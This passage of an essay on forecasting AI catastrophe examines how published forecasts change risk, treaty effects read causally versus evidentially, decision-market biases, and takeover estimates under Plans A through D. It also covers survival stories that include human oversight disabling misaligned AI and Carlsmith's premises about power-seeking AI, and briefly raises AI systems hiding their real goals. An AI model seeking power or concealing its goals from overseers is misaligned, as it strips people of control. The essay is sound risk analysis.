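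One person's probability of AI catastrophe is unlikely to have anything like the effect in these examples, but a joint warning might. In 2023, leading figures in the field signed a public statement warning of such a catastrophe, which is partly why one concerned participant halved their forecast of it.

### Judging the forecasters afterwards

If publishing a forecast changes the risk, the usual ways of scoring forecasters can reward the wrong people. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for none. Lower scores are better. These are the expected scores for four forecasts in the example, supposing that someone is left to calculate them:

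| Published forecast | Chance of a response | True risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 54.5% | 0.49 |
| 28.6% | 57.1% | 28.6% | 0.20 |
| 36% | 72% | 20.4% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 100% | 5% | 0.35 |

The forecaster who publishes 60% does humanity the most good but gets a worse score than the one who publishes the correct 28.6%. No catastrophe follows her forecast in 95 cases out of 100, and people may call her an alarmist. The best score goes to a forecaster who publishes about 36%, even though she knows that the true risk will then be about 20%. Her number makes a catastrophe less likely than the correct forecast would, and an unlikely event is easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues likewise distinguish a stable prediction from the one that scores best once its influence is included.

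If people acted on a warning, the absence of a disaster is therefore only weak evidence against the person who gave it. Blake cited the scare over Halley's Comet, the "population bomb" and Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000, as failed predictions of catastrophe. The comet is a fair example, since nobody could do anything about it. Y2K is a much worse one, because companies and governments spent years and a great deal of money repairing their software first. Judging the people who warned about Y2K would require knowing what would have happened without those repairs.

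A forecaster can keep a government response from making her forecast wrong by stating what she assumes. Suppose she gives a 60% chance of catastrophe if governments don't respond and a 5% chance if they do. If they respond and a catastrophe happens anyway, that counts against her 5% forecast. The 60% forecast remains untested, so she deserves neither blame nor credit for it. Her forecast of whether governments would respond can be scored in the usual way.

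### When dislike of a remedy changes beliefs about the danger

The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay coined the term "solution aversion" for the tendency to deny a problem because one dislikes the proposed solution. In an experiment they published in 2014, Republicans and Democrats in the United States read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century. Some also read about a solution based on government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, and others read about one based on the free market, such as new green technology. Among Republicans, 22% agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the solution was regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market. The solution made no difference to the Democrats' answers.

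Republicans' lower forecasts probably can't be explained entirely by an expectation that governments would adopt the carbon tax they read about. Someone with that expectation could reasonably forecast less warming, but Democrats had the same reason to lower their forecasts and didn't. The tendency to play down a problem when one dislikes the proposed solution isn't confined to conservatives either. In another of Campbell and Kay's experiments, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how common violent break-ins were when the proposed solution was looser gun laws rather than tighter ones.

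This could also happen with AI. Someone who hates the idea of a global treaty with inspections, or of a long pause in development, has a motive to believe that AI is safe enough without it. But we can't infer from an experiment on American partisans and climate change how much that motive affects forecasts of AI catastrophe, especially those made by amateur or professional forecasters.

At least some of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration don't fit the pattern. Blake, whose probability of existential catastrophe was at most 0.2%, put the chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity at 1.5% and called this "exceptionally worrisome". Blake also wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of such a disaster as they would to a 25% chance, since both were far too high. Another sceptic, Gus, said the group considered a 1% risk high. People who support precautions even at their own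 low estimates have little reason to lower those estimates to avoid precautions. However, supporting precautions in general is easier than supporting a particular costly one, and unlike Campbell and Kay, Rosenberg and colleagues didn't randomly vary the remedy.

The opposite bias is also possible. People who want a remedy have a motive to exaggerate the danger, knowingly or not. In the example above, anyone who cares only about preventing the catastrophe has reason to publish a forecast of at least 50%, because that makes the response certain, even though the true risk is then 5%.

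Some sceptics suspected safety organisations of something like this. Eve thought they had "powerful incentives" to conclude that an AI had met the conditions in the METR question. Blake thought a testing group might push a model into behaviour that only suggested a problem, and would have given a far lower probability to a model doing these things unprompted in the real world. This helps explain why Blake gave the METR finding a 15% chance, far above the sceptics' median of 1%, but would hardly worry more if it happened.

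Such suspicion does harm even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose governments in the example assume that people exaggerate, and discount all warnings by half. The chance of adoption then equals the published forecast instead of being twice as large. The forecast that remains accurate after governments respond to it rises from 28.6% to 38.7%, and so does the actual risk.

Both biases differ from taking politics into account. Someone who expects governments to act should have a lower headline probability. Someone who thinks a treaty would be oppressive may oppose it while believing that AI is very dangerous without one. If she thinks many other people will oppose the treaty too, she should think it less likely to be adopted, which raises her headline probability. Solution aversion would instead make her lower her estimate of the risk without a treaty.

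A survey could test whether people's opinion of a remedy affects their estimate of the risk. It would describe to some participants a remedy they like and to others one they dislike, then ask everyone how high the risk would be if nobody acted to reduce it. The remedy shouldn't affect the answers, because the question assumes that nobody adopts it. The researchers would need to make clear that they had chosen the remedy at random. Otherwise, participants who read about a drastic remedy might reasonably think that experts had proposed it because the danger was great.

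## Why risk given a policy is not the effect of the policy

A forecaster who hears that governments have signed an AI treaty also learns that they were willing to sign it. If they signed because AI had started to look very dangerous, the news may raise the forecaster's estimate of the risk, even though the treaty itself reduces that risk.

Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people could read the adversarial collaboration's conditional questions, such as the one about AI regulation, in two ways. On the causal reading, a participant adds AI regulation to the world, keeps everything else the same, and estimates how much the risk changes. On the evidential reading, the participant imagines learning in 2030 that the United States has regulated AI, and accounts for whatever that suggests about the years in between.

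Judging by what participants wrote, the researchers believe most chose the evidential reading. Xander, a concerned participant, would have lowered their risk estimate to "maybe 25%" after a year in which the economy grew by more than 15%. Xander thought such growth would mean that extremely capable AI had arrived and that humanity had survived a year of it. The growth itself wouldn't have reduced the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues also note that AI regulations might reduce the risk, but if legislators have passed them by 2030, they may have done so because AI developed in ways that frightened them. So a participant who would worry more after hearing about the regulations doesn't necessarily think they are harmful.

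### A treaty that works but looks harmful

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the danger from AI is severe and a 70% chance that it is mild. Without a treaty, the risk of catastrophe is 60% if the danger is severe and 2% if it is mild. A treaty would halve both figures, to 30% and 1%. Governments have some idea of the danger before they decide, so they sign a treaty in 60% of severe worlds but only 10% of mild ones. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, we would expect:

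| | Worlds | Risk in each | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe danger, treaty | 180 | 30% | 54 |
| Severe danger, no treaty | 120 | 60% | 72 |
| Mild danger, treaty | 70 | 1% | 0.7 |
| Mild danger, no treaty | 630 | 2% | 12.6 |

Of the 250 worlds with a treaty, 54.7 end in catastrophe, a risk of 21.9%. Of the 750 worlds without one, 84.6 end in catastrophe, a risk of 11.3%. The treaty halves the risk wherever governments sign it, but the risk is still almost twice as high in worlds with a treaty because 72% of them are severe, compared with 16% of worlds without one.

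To find the effect of the treaty, we have to impose it on all 1,000 worlds. The 300 severe worlds then produce 90 catastrophes and the 700 mild ones produce 7, a risk of 9.7%. If nobody ever signs a treaty, the same worlds produce 180 and 14 catastrophes, a risk of 19.4%. On average, the treaty lowers the risk by 9.7 percentage points.

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, has a notation for this difference. P(U | T) is the probability of catastrophe given that we observe a treaty, and P(U | do(T)) is the probability if somebody imposes one. With d standing for the level of danger, the two are:

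P(U | T) = Σ P(U | T, d) × P(d | T) = 0.72 × 30% + 0.28 × 1% = 21.9%

P(U | do(T)) = Σ P(U | T, d) × P(d) = 0.30 × 30% + 0.70 × 1% = 9.7%

The second line, the adjustment formula, uses the same risks as the first but weights them by how common each level of danger is overall, instead of how common it is where governments sign. It works only if d captures everything that affects both the chance of a treaty and the chance of catastrophe.

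The effect also differs greatly from the average in some worlds. Losing the treaty would raise the risk from 21.9% to 43.8% in the 250 worlds that have one, while gaining one would lower it from 11.3% to 5.6% in the other 750. Defending a treaty that frightened governments have signed therefore prevents far more risk than forcing one on governments that see little reason for it.

The evidential figures are the right ones for calculating the headline probability. By the law of total probability, 0.25 × 21.9% + 0.75 × 11.3% gives 13.9%, whereas the causal figures would wrongly give 17%. But a legislator deciding whether to support the treaty needs the causal figures.

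Mixing the two readings produces numbers that are correct on neither. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the risk if an event happened and calculated the risk if it didn't. If someone with the beliefs in this example had answered causally, with 9.7%, that calculation would have put the risk without a treaty at 15.3%. The correct figure is 11.3% on the evidential reading and 19.4% on the causal one.

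A useful policy can also appear to do nothing. If governments signed in 33% of mild worlds instead of 10%, the risk would be 13.7% with a treaty and 13.8% without. Similarly, the concerned group's median risk forecasts were the same with and without required testing, but testing could still have a real benefit.

The bias can also go in the other direction. Suppose governments are competent in half of all worlds, where the risk is 10%, and incompetent in the rest, where it is 30%. Competent governments sign a treaty half the time and incompetent ones a tenth of the time, but the treaty has no effect on the risk. The risk is then 13.3% given a treaty and 22.9% without one, so the treaty appears to lower the risk by almost ten percentage points. The concerned group's medians for AI regulation differed by about the same amount. Its members may have thought that the regulation would work, or that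 a country able to pass it would cope better anyway. If they mostly took its passage as a sign of danger, they must have thought the regulation would reduce the risk by more than their answers suggest.

Malcolm Sharpe, a reader of the newsletter AI Snake Oil, thought this sort of problem ruined the whole approach. An official who hears that the risk from asteroids is close to zero, because people would deflect any that came near, shouldn't conclude that deflection is unnecessary. We can estimate the asteroid risk if nobody acts, but Sharpe saw no such baseline for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a good product. That is a fair complaint about p(doom), but estimating the effect of one treaty only requires comparing the same world with and without it. Both cases include whatever safety work companies would do regardless, so the comparison doesn't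 need a baseline without any.

### Betting on decisions

People who want to choose policies by betting on them have argued about this problem for more than twenty years. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, so a price of 20 cents suggests a probability of about 20%. In *Decision Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson (1999) proposed using such markets to estimate the results of policies, such as the crime rate given gun control. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) sets out a later and more ambitious version called futarchy, in which voters would say what they want and speculators would bet on which policies would achieve it.

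For a treaty, the organisers would run two markets. Bets in the first count only if governments sign, and bets in the second only if they don't. In either case, traders in the other market get their money back. In the example above, well-informed traders would price a catastrophe at about 22 cents in the first market and 11 cents in the second, and an official who compared the prices would refuse to sign a treaty that halves the risk. (Traders couldn't collect their winnings after human extinction, so a real market would have to use a milder outcome.)

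*Prediction market does not imply causation*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, begins with a very similar case. Traders expect higher carbon dioxide emissions if a climate treaty becomes law, but only because rising emissions frighten voters into demanding one. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), made the same general argument using an American presidential election.

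The problem is easy to overlook when a causal story is obvious. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) describes a day on which the market probability that Graham Platner would drop out of a Democratic primary in Maine rose from 9% to 96%, while the Democrats' chance of winning the election rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing 9 points by 0.87 suggests that his candidacy was lowering his party's chance of winning by about 10 points. The post acknowledges that this assumes the news didn't change the party's prospects in some other way. It then recommends Hanson's conditional contracts as a cleaner way to get the information a decision-maker needs. They would give cleaner conditional probabilities, but a candidate might be more likely to drop out when the party has a strong replacement ready, and the contracts wouldn't separate that from the effect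 of his leaving.

Hanson has discussed the problem, which he calls decision selection bias, since 1999. In his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, he traces it to decision-makers who use information that traders lack. His example is a company's board deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. If the board knows more than the traders do, its choice reveals something about the company, and prices that allow for this may favour keeping the executive even when the traders' own information favours dismissal. He thought such cases were rare and that organisers could avoid them by letting insiders trade, announcing the time of the decision and using the prices from just before it.

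Dynomight returned to the subject in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), with an example in which the decision-maker follows the market. There are two coins, and the organisers will flip whichever has the higher price and cancel the bets on the other. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result on every flip, and traders think there is a 59% chance that this result is heads. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B. If somebody discovers that B always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organisers will flip A, and traders who bet on B will get their money back. If B always lands heads, those traders will win.

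Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, revealing the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. Before that, they bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. By the time the market closed, everyone knew about coin B and the bias had gone. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that the early prices were badly biased. But he blames the order of events, in which traders set a price, then new information appears, and then somebody decides.

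In Dynomight's second version, the bias can last until the end. Each day, the market has a 1-in-30 chance of closing at once, and there is an equal chance that the organisers reveal the truth about B. Half the time the market closes first, and the organisers flip B because its contract costs more. Otherwise they reveal the truth first, and flip B only if it always lands heads. In 100 runs, they would flip B about 79.5 times and get 59 heads, so a contract on B is worth 74 cents although the coin has only a 59% chance of heads. Hanson agrees that this price is biased too. He proposes holding a separate market just before each possible decision time, with waiting as a third option.

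Another post, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that even this wouldn't be enough, because a policy's approval gives each trader evidence about the others' private information. In one example, a government considers a bailout before a possible economic crisis. The bailout would help, but traders take its approval as confirmation that a crisis is coming, so market prices favor rejecting it. The post also cites a study by Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz of markets at Ford, where employees bet on how customers would rate possible car features if the company tested them. Prices for the weaker features were much too high. The post suggests that selection bias may be the cause, since a decision to test a feature implies that somebody thought it promising, but acknowledges that the evidence is limited.

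Hanson has the stronger argument about an ideal market, because if the final price reflects everything the decision depends on, the decision reveals nothing new. But this helps little with an AI treaty, which would follow the order of events Hanson warns against: governments would negotiate for years, see secret test results and intelligence reports, react to accidents, and feel no obligation to follow a price.

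### Leaving the policy to chance

If a coin flip decides whether governments adopt a policy, adoption is not evidence of how dangerous the world is. Hanson and Dynomight both suggest making some decisions at random this way. In Dynomight's version, an official rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the official decides however she likes, and she may use the market prices. On 20, the bets count and a coin flip decides. Traders therefore only need to consider worlds in which the decision was random.

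Chance also solves a different problem, which would exist even if adoption revealed nothing. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that when a decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, an expert can profit by lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. The last expert to bet agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the forecast for wind. If she also claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, the worse investment by her own estimate, and she expects to be paid for correcting the solar forecast.

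Chen and colleagues prove that a market can reliably reward honesty only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker can take her preferred action with a probability as close to 100% as she likes, but she then has to divide each expert's score by the probability of the action she took. The score for a forecast about an action with a 1% chance is therefore multiplied by 100 if she takes that action. The researchers compare her to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the less likely ones are worth proportionally more.

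Making decisions at random means that somebody must sometimes do what looks like the wrong thing. Dynomight hopes that NATO won't use dice to decide on a no-fly zone, and no government would sign or abandon an AI treaty on a coin flip. Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias* suggests a milder scheme, which randomly rejects about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. As Hanson says there, this fixes the estimates for rejecting a policy but may leave those for adopting it biased.

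Rare randomisation also makes manipulation cheap. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives the hypothetical example of a bad contractor that wants a government contract. The bets count only 1% of the time. The rest of the time, officials look at the prices and follow them in 80% of cases. The contractor loses its money only if the bets count and the coin flip awards it the contract, which has a 0.5% chance of happening. It could therefore risk nearly 160 times the value of the contract on pushing up its own price and still expect to gain.

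Chen and colleagues also propose asking one expert which action to take and rewarding her according to the result. This needs no randomness and works for a decision-maker who wants the best expected outcome. However, it produces only a recommendation, so the decision-maker doesn't learn how much the policy would reduce the risk or whether the reduction outweighs the policy's drawbacks.

In a survey, the coin flip can be imaginary. The organisers could ask for the risk of catastrophe with and without a treaty if a lottery, unconnected to the danger from AI, decided whether there was one. In the example above, a careful forecaster would answer 9.7% with the treaty and 19.4% without it. These questions are easy to ask, but nobody could score the answers because the lottery won't take place. The lottery is also hard to imagine. A treaty imposed on governments that didn't want it might be poorly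 enforced, and a forecaster who considers this will estimate the effect of a weaker treaty than the one governments would choose to sign.

A vote that could easily have gone either way is more realistic. Hanson has suggested election markets in which bets count only if the result is very close. Forecasters could likewise compare two similar worlds, one where a parliament ratifies a treaty by one vote and one where it rejects the treaty by one vote. But their estimates would apply only to treaties with barely enough support, which governments might soon weaken or abandon.

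### Asking separately for each level of danger

A forecaster can also supply the inputs to the adjustment formula directly. She gives the probability that the danger is severe, and the risk with and without a treaty if the danger is severe and if it is mild. This needs five numbers instead of two, but she can describe a treaty that governments sign willingly, and her answers show how much it reduces risk at each level of danger. In the example, the treaty removes 30 points of risk if the danger is severe and one point if it is mild.

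The severity levels have to be narrow enough. Suppose "severe" covers two equally likely cases, with risks of 80% and 40% without a treaty. Governments sign a treaty in 90% of the worse cases and 30% of the better ones, and it halves the risk in both. A forecaster who reads the questions evidentially will put the risk in severe worlds at 35% with a treaty and 45% without one. The treaty removes 30 points of risk on average, but it seems to remove only 10 because she still infers from its signing that she is probably in the worse case.

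She would also have to make separate estimates for different levels of anything else that affects the chances of both a treaty and a catastrophe, such as the competence of governments. With two levels of danger and two of competence, she would already need eight conditional risks, plus the probabilities of the four combinations. She mustn't hold fixed anything that the treaty changes. If she compares worlds in which companies train equally powerful AI systems, she will miss the benefit of a treaty that works by stopping them. Dynomight considers the same remedy for markets but dislikes it because it is usually hard, and sometimes impossible, to work out which factors to hold fixed.

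### Fixing what people know when the policy begins

The organisers could instead hold the evidence constant by describing what governments and the public know about AI on a particular date, then asking for the risk by 2100 if governments sign a treaty the following month and if they don't. If signing reveals nothing beyond that description, the forecaster gives severe danger the same probability in both cases, and the difference between her answers is the effect of the treaty.

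A date prevents later events from causing the treaty, but it doesn't remove hidden causes that already exist. In Dynomight's example, a billionaire has just bought a company with a bad chief executive, and is rumoured to hate the executive and want to destroy the company. If the billionaire dismisses the executive next month, traders should expect the share price to fall over the next two years, because the dismissal suggests that the rumours are true. Governments that sign an AI treaty might likewise have seen test results that the public hasn't.

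Even if the organisers tell forecasters to assume that governments know no more than the public, the forecasters will still wonder why governments signed in one case and not in the other on the same evidence. They may conclude that the governments that signed were more competent. The organisers could supply a reason, such as one negotiator falling ill, but this is a more believable version of the imaginary lottery.

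The answers also depend on what evidence the description includes. If the chance of severe danger is 30%, the treaty lowers the risk by 9.7 percentage points. If the description included test results that raised that chance to 70%, the treaty would lower the risk by 21.3 points. An estimate of the treaty's effect based on what people know today may therefore be much too low for the circumstances in which governments would be most likely to sign.

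## Individual estimates that state the response they assume

A few researchers have published risk estimates that assume a particular response, or no response. Some also say how likely they think the response is, which lets readers see how much of their worry is about politics.

### No effort at all

In comments under his 2023 post on doom, Christiano first put the chance of an AI takeover at 50% if nobody made any policy effort to avoid one, compared with 22% given realistic efforts. He then clarified that 50% was closer to his estimate for takeover by AI systems that humans build, assuming no effort to avoid it. Without that assumption, his estimate for such systems was 15%.

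His 50% is much lower than the 95% of the commenter he was answering, because he thought companies might solve the problem without new laws. He reasoned that a controllable system is a better product, and that even modest concern among staff and managers might be enough. He also felt he had very little idea how hard the problem was. For example, he didn't know whether AI systems would hide their real goals, or whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would also be honest about hard ones.

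Christiano warned that "no effort" is seriously ambiguous, partly because it's hard to separate voluntary measures from regulation. In the world he had in mind, police forces and armies still buy AI systems and use them to enforce the law and win wars, but governments pass no new laws against AI. If nobody ever tried to avoid takeover, he thought the chance of takeover might eventually reach 80–90%, provided nothing else went wrong first. He doubted that this scenario was fully coherent. It seems odd to imagine AI systems becoming increasingly dangerous while the companies that sell them never try to control them.

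Christiano's 15% comes almost entirely from futures in which people try to avoid a takeover. People are already trying, so the future his 50% assumes, in which nobody does, has almost no chance of happening and adds almost nothing to the 15%. The difference of 35 points is his estimate of how much all these efforts together reduce the risk. A legislator can't tell from it how much one more law would reduce the risk.

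### Greenblatt's plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead compared several levels of effort, from Plan D up to Plan A. Plan D is roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. He tentatively estimated the risk of AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A.

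He has since lowered his estimate of how much Plan A would reduce the risk. In July 2026 he and five co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. His estimates for that project were still about 45% for Plan D but about 19% for Plan A, a difference of 26 points. He may not have become more pessimistic about the technology. One explanation is that his earlier 7% estimate was for a nearly ideal agreement, and governments would probably carry out parts of a real one badly.

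Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, describes the agreement, under which the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them all to data centres that each side could inspect. In the scenario's estimate, inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and a government would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage with the rest.

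The agreement therefore has to last long enough to be useful, but not so long that the hidden chips matter. According to the post, the main danger of going too slowly is that the deal would collapse. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before they lapsed, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A forecaster who gives a risk "under Plan A" has to decide how long governments will keep to it, so her estimate still depends partly on political judgement even after she assumes that they sign.

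The scenario also assumes that the United States has unusual foresight and makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would. A real government that signed such a treaty might be less wise. A forecaster who pictures the scenario's government may therefore give a low risk estimate partly because of that government's competence rather than the treaty itself.

### The same plans, judged by several people

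Eli Lifland, another of the authors, compared the plans in a supplement. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Lifland's estimates and how likely five of the authors thought each plan was to happen. Takeover here means that AI systems with their own goals take control.

| Plan | Response | Risk of takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified international slowdown | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
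| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra time on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | US regulation buys time, without sabotage | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but was confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the headline risk by 4.7 percentage points on Lifland's figures and by 2.6 on Greenblatt's latest figures.

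Lifland's risk estimates assume that somebody attempts each plan from early 2029, whereas the last column gives the chance that the plan happens. If the two governments open talks and fail, they have attempted Plan A but may end up in Plan D. Anyone who wants to multiply the columns needs to know whether to count that future under Plan A or Plan D.

The authors disagree much more about the risk of takeover under Plan D, in which companies race, than under Plan A. Their estimates for Plan D run from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project), while those for Plan A all fall between 19% and 30%. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo nearly agree on the politics, giving Plan D a 28% and a 30% chance of happening. But Plan D contributes about 13 points to Greenblatt's overall risk and 27 to Kokotajlo's, almost entirely because they disagree about how dangerous a race would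 be. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, differs more on the politics and gives Plan D a 50% chance.

Estimates of takeover risk for Plan C, as the scenario tells it, range from about 20% (Greenblatt) to about 70% (Larsen and Kokotajlo). Greenblatt's 20% is almost the same as his 19% for Plan A. This probably doesn't show that one company's decision to pause for a few months achieves nearly everything a treaty could, because the 20% is for one version of Plan C, while his estimate for Plan A may cover many versions, some of them badly executed. Lifland's estimate for Plan C was 60% in the supplement but about 50% for the version in the story. Takeover also isn't the only danger. Plan A is meant to spread control of AI more widely, which a company pausing on its own doesn't do.

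Another difficulty is that one plan can turn into another. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview, Kokotajlo says that the United States should now regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. That would begin as Plan C+ and, if it worked, end as Plan A. The authors would therefore have to classify each future either by where it ends up or by what governments try first.

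The interview gives Plan A, "or something like it", a 5–20% chance of happening. This is a little higher than the range in the table, perhaps because the wording is looser. Lawfare also mentions in a podcast description that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

Kokotajlo also gives about a 15% chance of "total catastrophe" even under Plan A. That is lower than any of the authors' estimates of takeover risk under the same plan, so either he means something narrower than takeover or he has become more optimistic.

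### A ban as one of four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list the ways in which humanity could survive. Their four stories are:

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard, so nobody builds extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals give it no reason to destroy us.
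- **Oversight:** some AI systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They treat the stories as layers of protection, so a catastrophe happens only if all four fail. They calculate its probability by multiplying together each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier layers have failed.

They work through the beliefs of several imaginary people. The first four columns below each give the chance that one layer succeeds if the earlier ones have failed. The last column shows the result when the ban is left out of the multiplication.

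| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Catastrophe | Catastrophe if a ban is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

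The 30% chance of a ban lowers the cultural plateau fan's risk estimate by about 20 percentage points, but it would make very little difference to the estimate of someone who expected alignment to work anyway.

The paper contains two small errors. It says the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their probabilities of catastrophe. Their probabilities of survival, 99.99% and 34.4%, differ by a factor of about three. For someone who gives each layer a 5–25% chance of success, the paper also puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 24–81%, but the lower end should be about 32%.

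The ban column gives the probability that governments adopt a ban and that it prevents catastrophe for the whole period Cappelen and colleagues consider, which is a few thousand years. Their definition of catastrophe includes extinction, near-extinction and a world in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices. Someone who thinks governments have a 60% chance of adopting a ban, and that an adopted ban has a 50% chance of lasting, should enter 30%. Cappelen and colleagues mention accidents that turned people against a technology, such as the *Hindenburg* disaster, but point out that none has held back a technology for a thousand years.

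They see three obstacles to a ban. People don't agree that AI is an existential threat, governments and companies badly want what it offers, and anyone who stops alone leaves the race to rivals. They think a large accident might overcome the first obstacle, and perhaps the third by giving governments something obvious to agree on. But small accidents probably wouldn't persuade anyone, and the largest are less likely to happen.

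#### Are the layers independent?

The calculation doesn't require the layers to be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. But people have to account for those failures when they choose each number, and it's easy to write down 50% four times without doing so.

Suppose that humanity is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. A ban, alignment and oversight each have an 80% chance of success if it is competent and a 20% chance if it isn't, so each has a 50% chance at the outset. A technical plateau has a 50% chance either way. Multiplying the four 50% chances of failure gives a 6.25% probability of catastrophe, but the true probability is 13%. If the ban fails, humanity is probably incompetent, so the chance that alignment succeeds is only 32%. If alignment fails too, oversight has a 24% chance of success.

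The dependence could also run the other way, if danger persuades governments to act. Suppose alignment has a 50% chance of success, and governments ban the research in 80% of the worlds where it would fail but only 20% of those where it would succeed. The overall chance of a ban is again 50%. If governments don't ban the research, that is good evidence that AI is fairly safe, and the chance that alignment succeeds rises to 80%. If the other two layers each have a 50% chance of success, the probability of catastrophe is 2.5%.

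The answer can therefore be 2.5%, 6.25% or 13%, even though each layer looks equally strong in all three cases. To choose between these figures, a forecaster has to say why a ban would fail.

Cappelen and colleagues describe a more troubling link between the layers, in which better safeguards make a ban on more powerful AI less likely. In their example, an AI system in 2030 is capable of destroying a small city, but safety technology stops it. Since nothing terrible happens, nobody bans more powerful systems, and one of these destroys humanity in 2040. They suggest preparing to use accidents to win support for a ban, and they think this may be a reason to prefer making companies pay for harm afterwards over licensing their products in advance. They don't conclude that people should allow accidents, since preventing one also prevents the harm it would do. Still, choosing payment afterwards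 over licensing seems risky, because it gives up a protection that works now for a ban that may never come.

Their main conclusion is that the chance of catastrophe is at least about 5%. Someone who gives an 80% chance to one of the plateaus would need to be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to get below 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but a forecaster who is confident in a lasting ban could get below 5% without any confidence about the technology.

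### Responses hidden inside premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* instead derives its estimate of catastrophe from six premises that must all be true by 2070. None of them mentions a treaty or a regulator, but governments could affect at least five. The probabilities are his original ones, and each is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Probability | Example of a response that could lower it |
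|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | A long pause in research |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Heavy penalties for harm |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Public money for safety research |
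| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | Testing before deployment |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Emergency action after the first failures |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The fifth premise probably depends the most on politics. His 40% leaves a 60% chance that the harm stops short of disempowering humanity. Suppose half of that 60% depends on governments reacting to the first trillion dollars of damage. If they didn't react, the premise's probability would rise to 70% and the total would rise from 5.1% to 9%. Another reader could accept the same 40% but think that, in the remaining 60% of cases, AI systems would fail to take over however badly governments behaved. Her total would stay at 5.1%.

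In 2023 a group of superforecasters reviewed the argument and put their own probabilities on its premises, arriving at a lower overall estimate of the risk than Carlsmith's. Separate probabilities are more useful than a single number because they show roughly where such forecasters disagree with him. But a low probability on the fifth premise could still mean either that they trust governments or that they think AI takeover is hard. To separate these, the reviewers would have needed to estimate it twice, once assuming that governments react strongly and once assuming that they don't.

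#### Too many stages

Yudkowsky has argued that estimates of this kind are biased towards low answers, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing many steps that lead to it, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. One of his examples is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to get through, given him about a 50% chance at each and multiplied.

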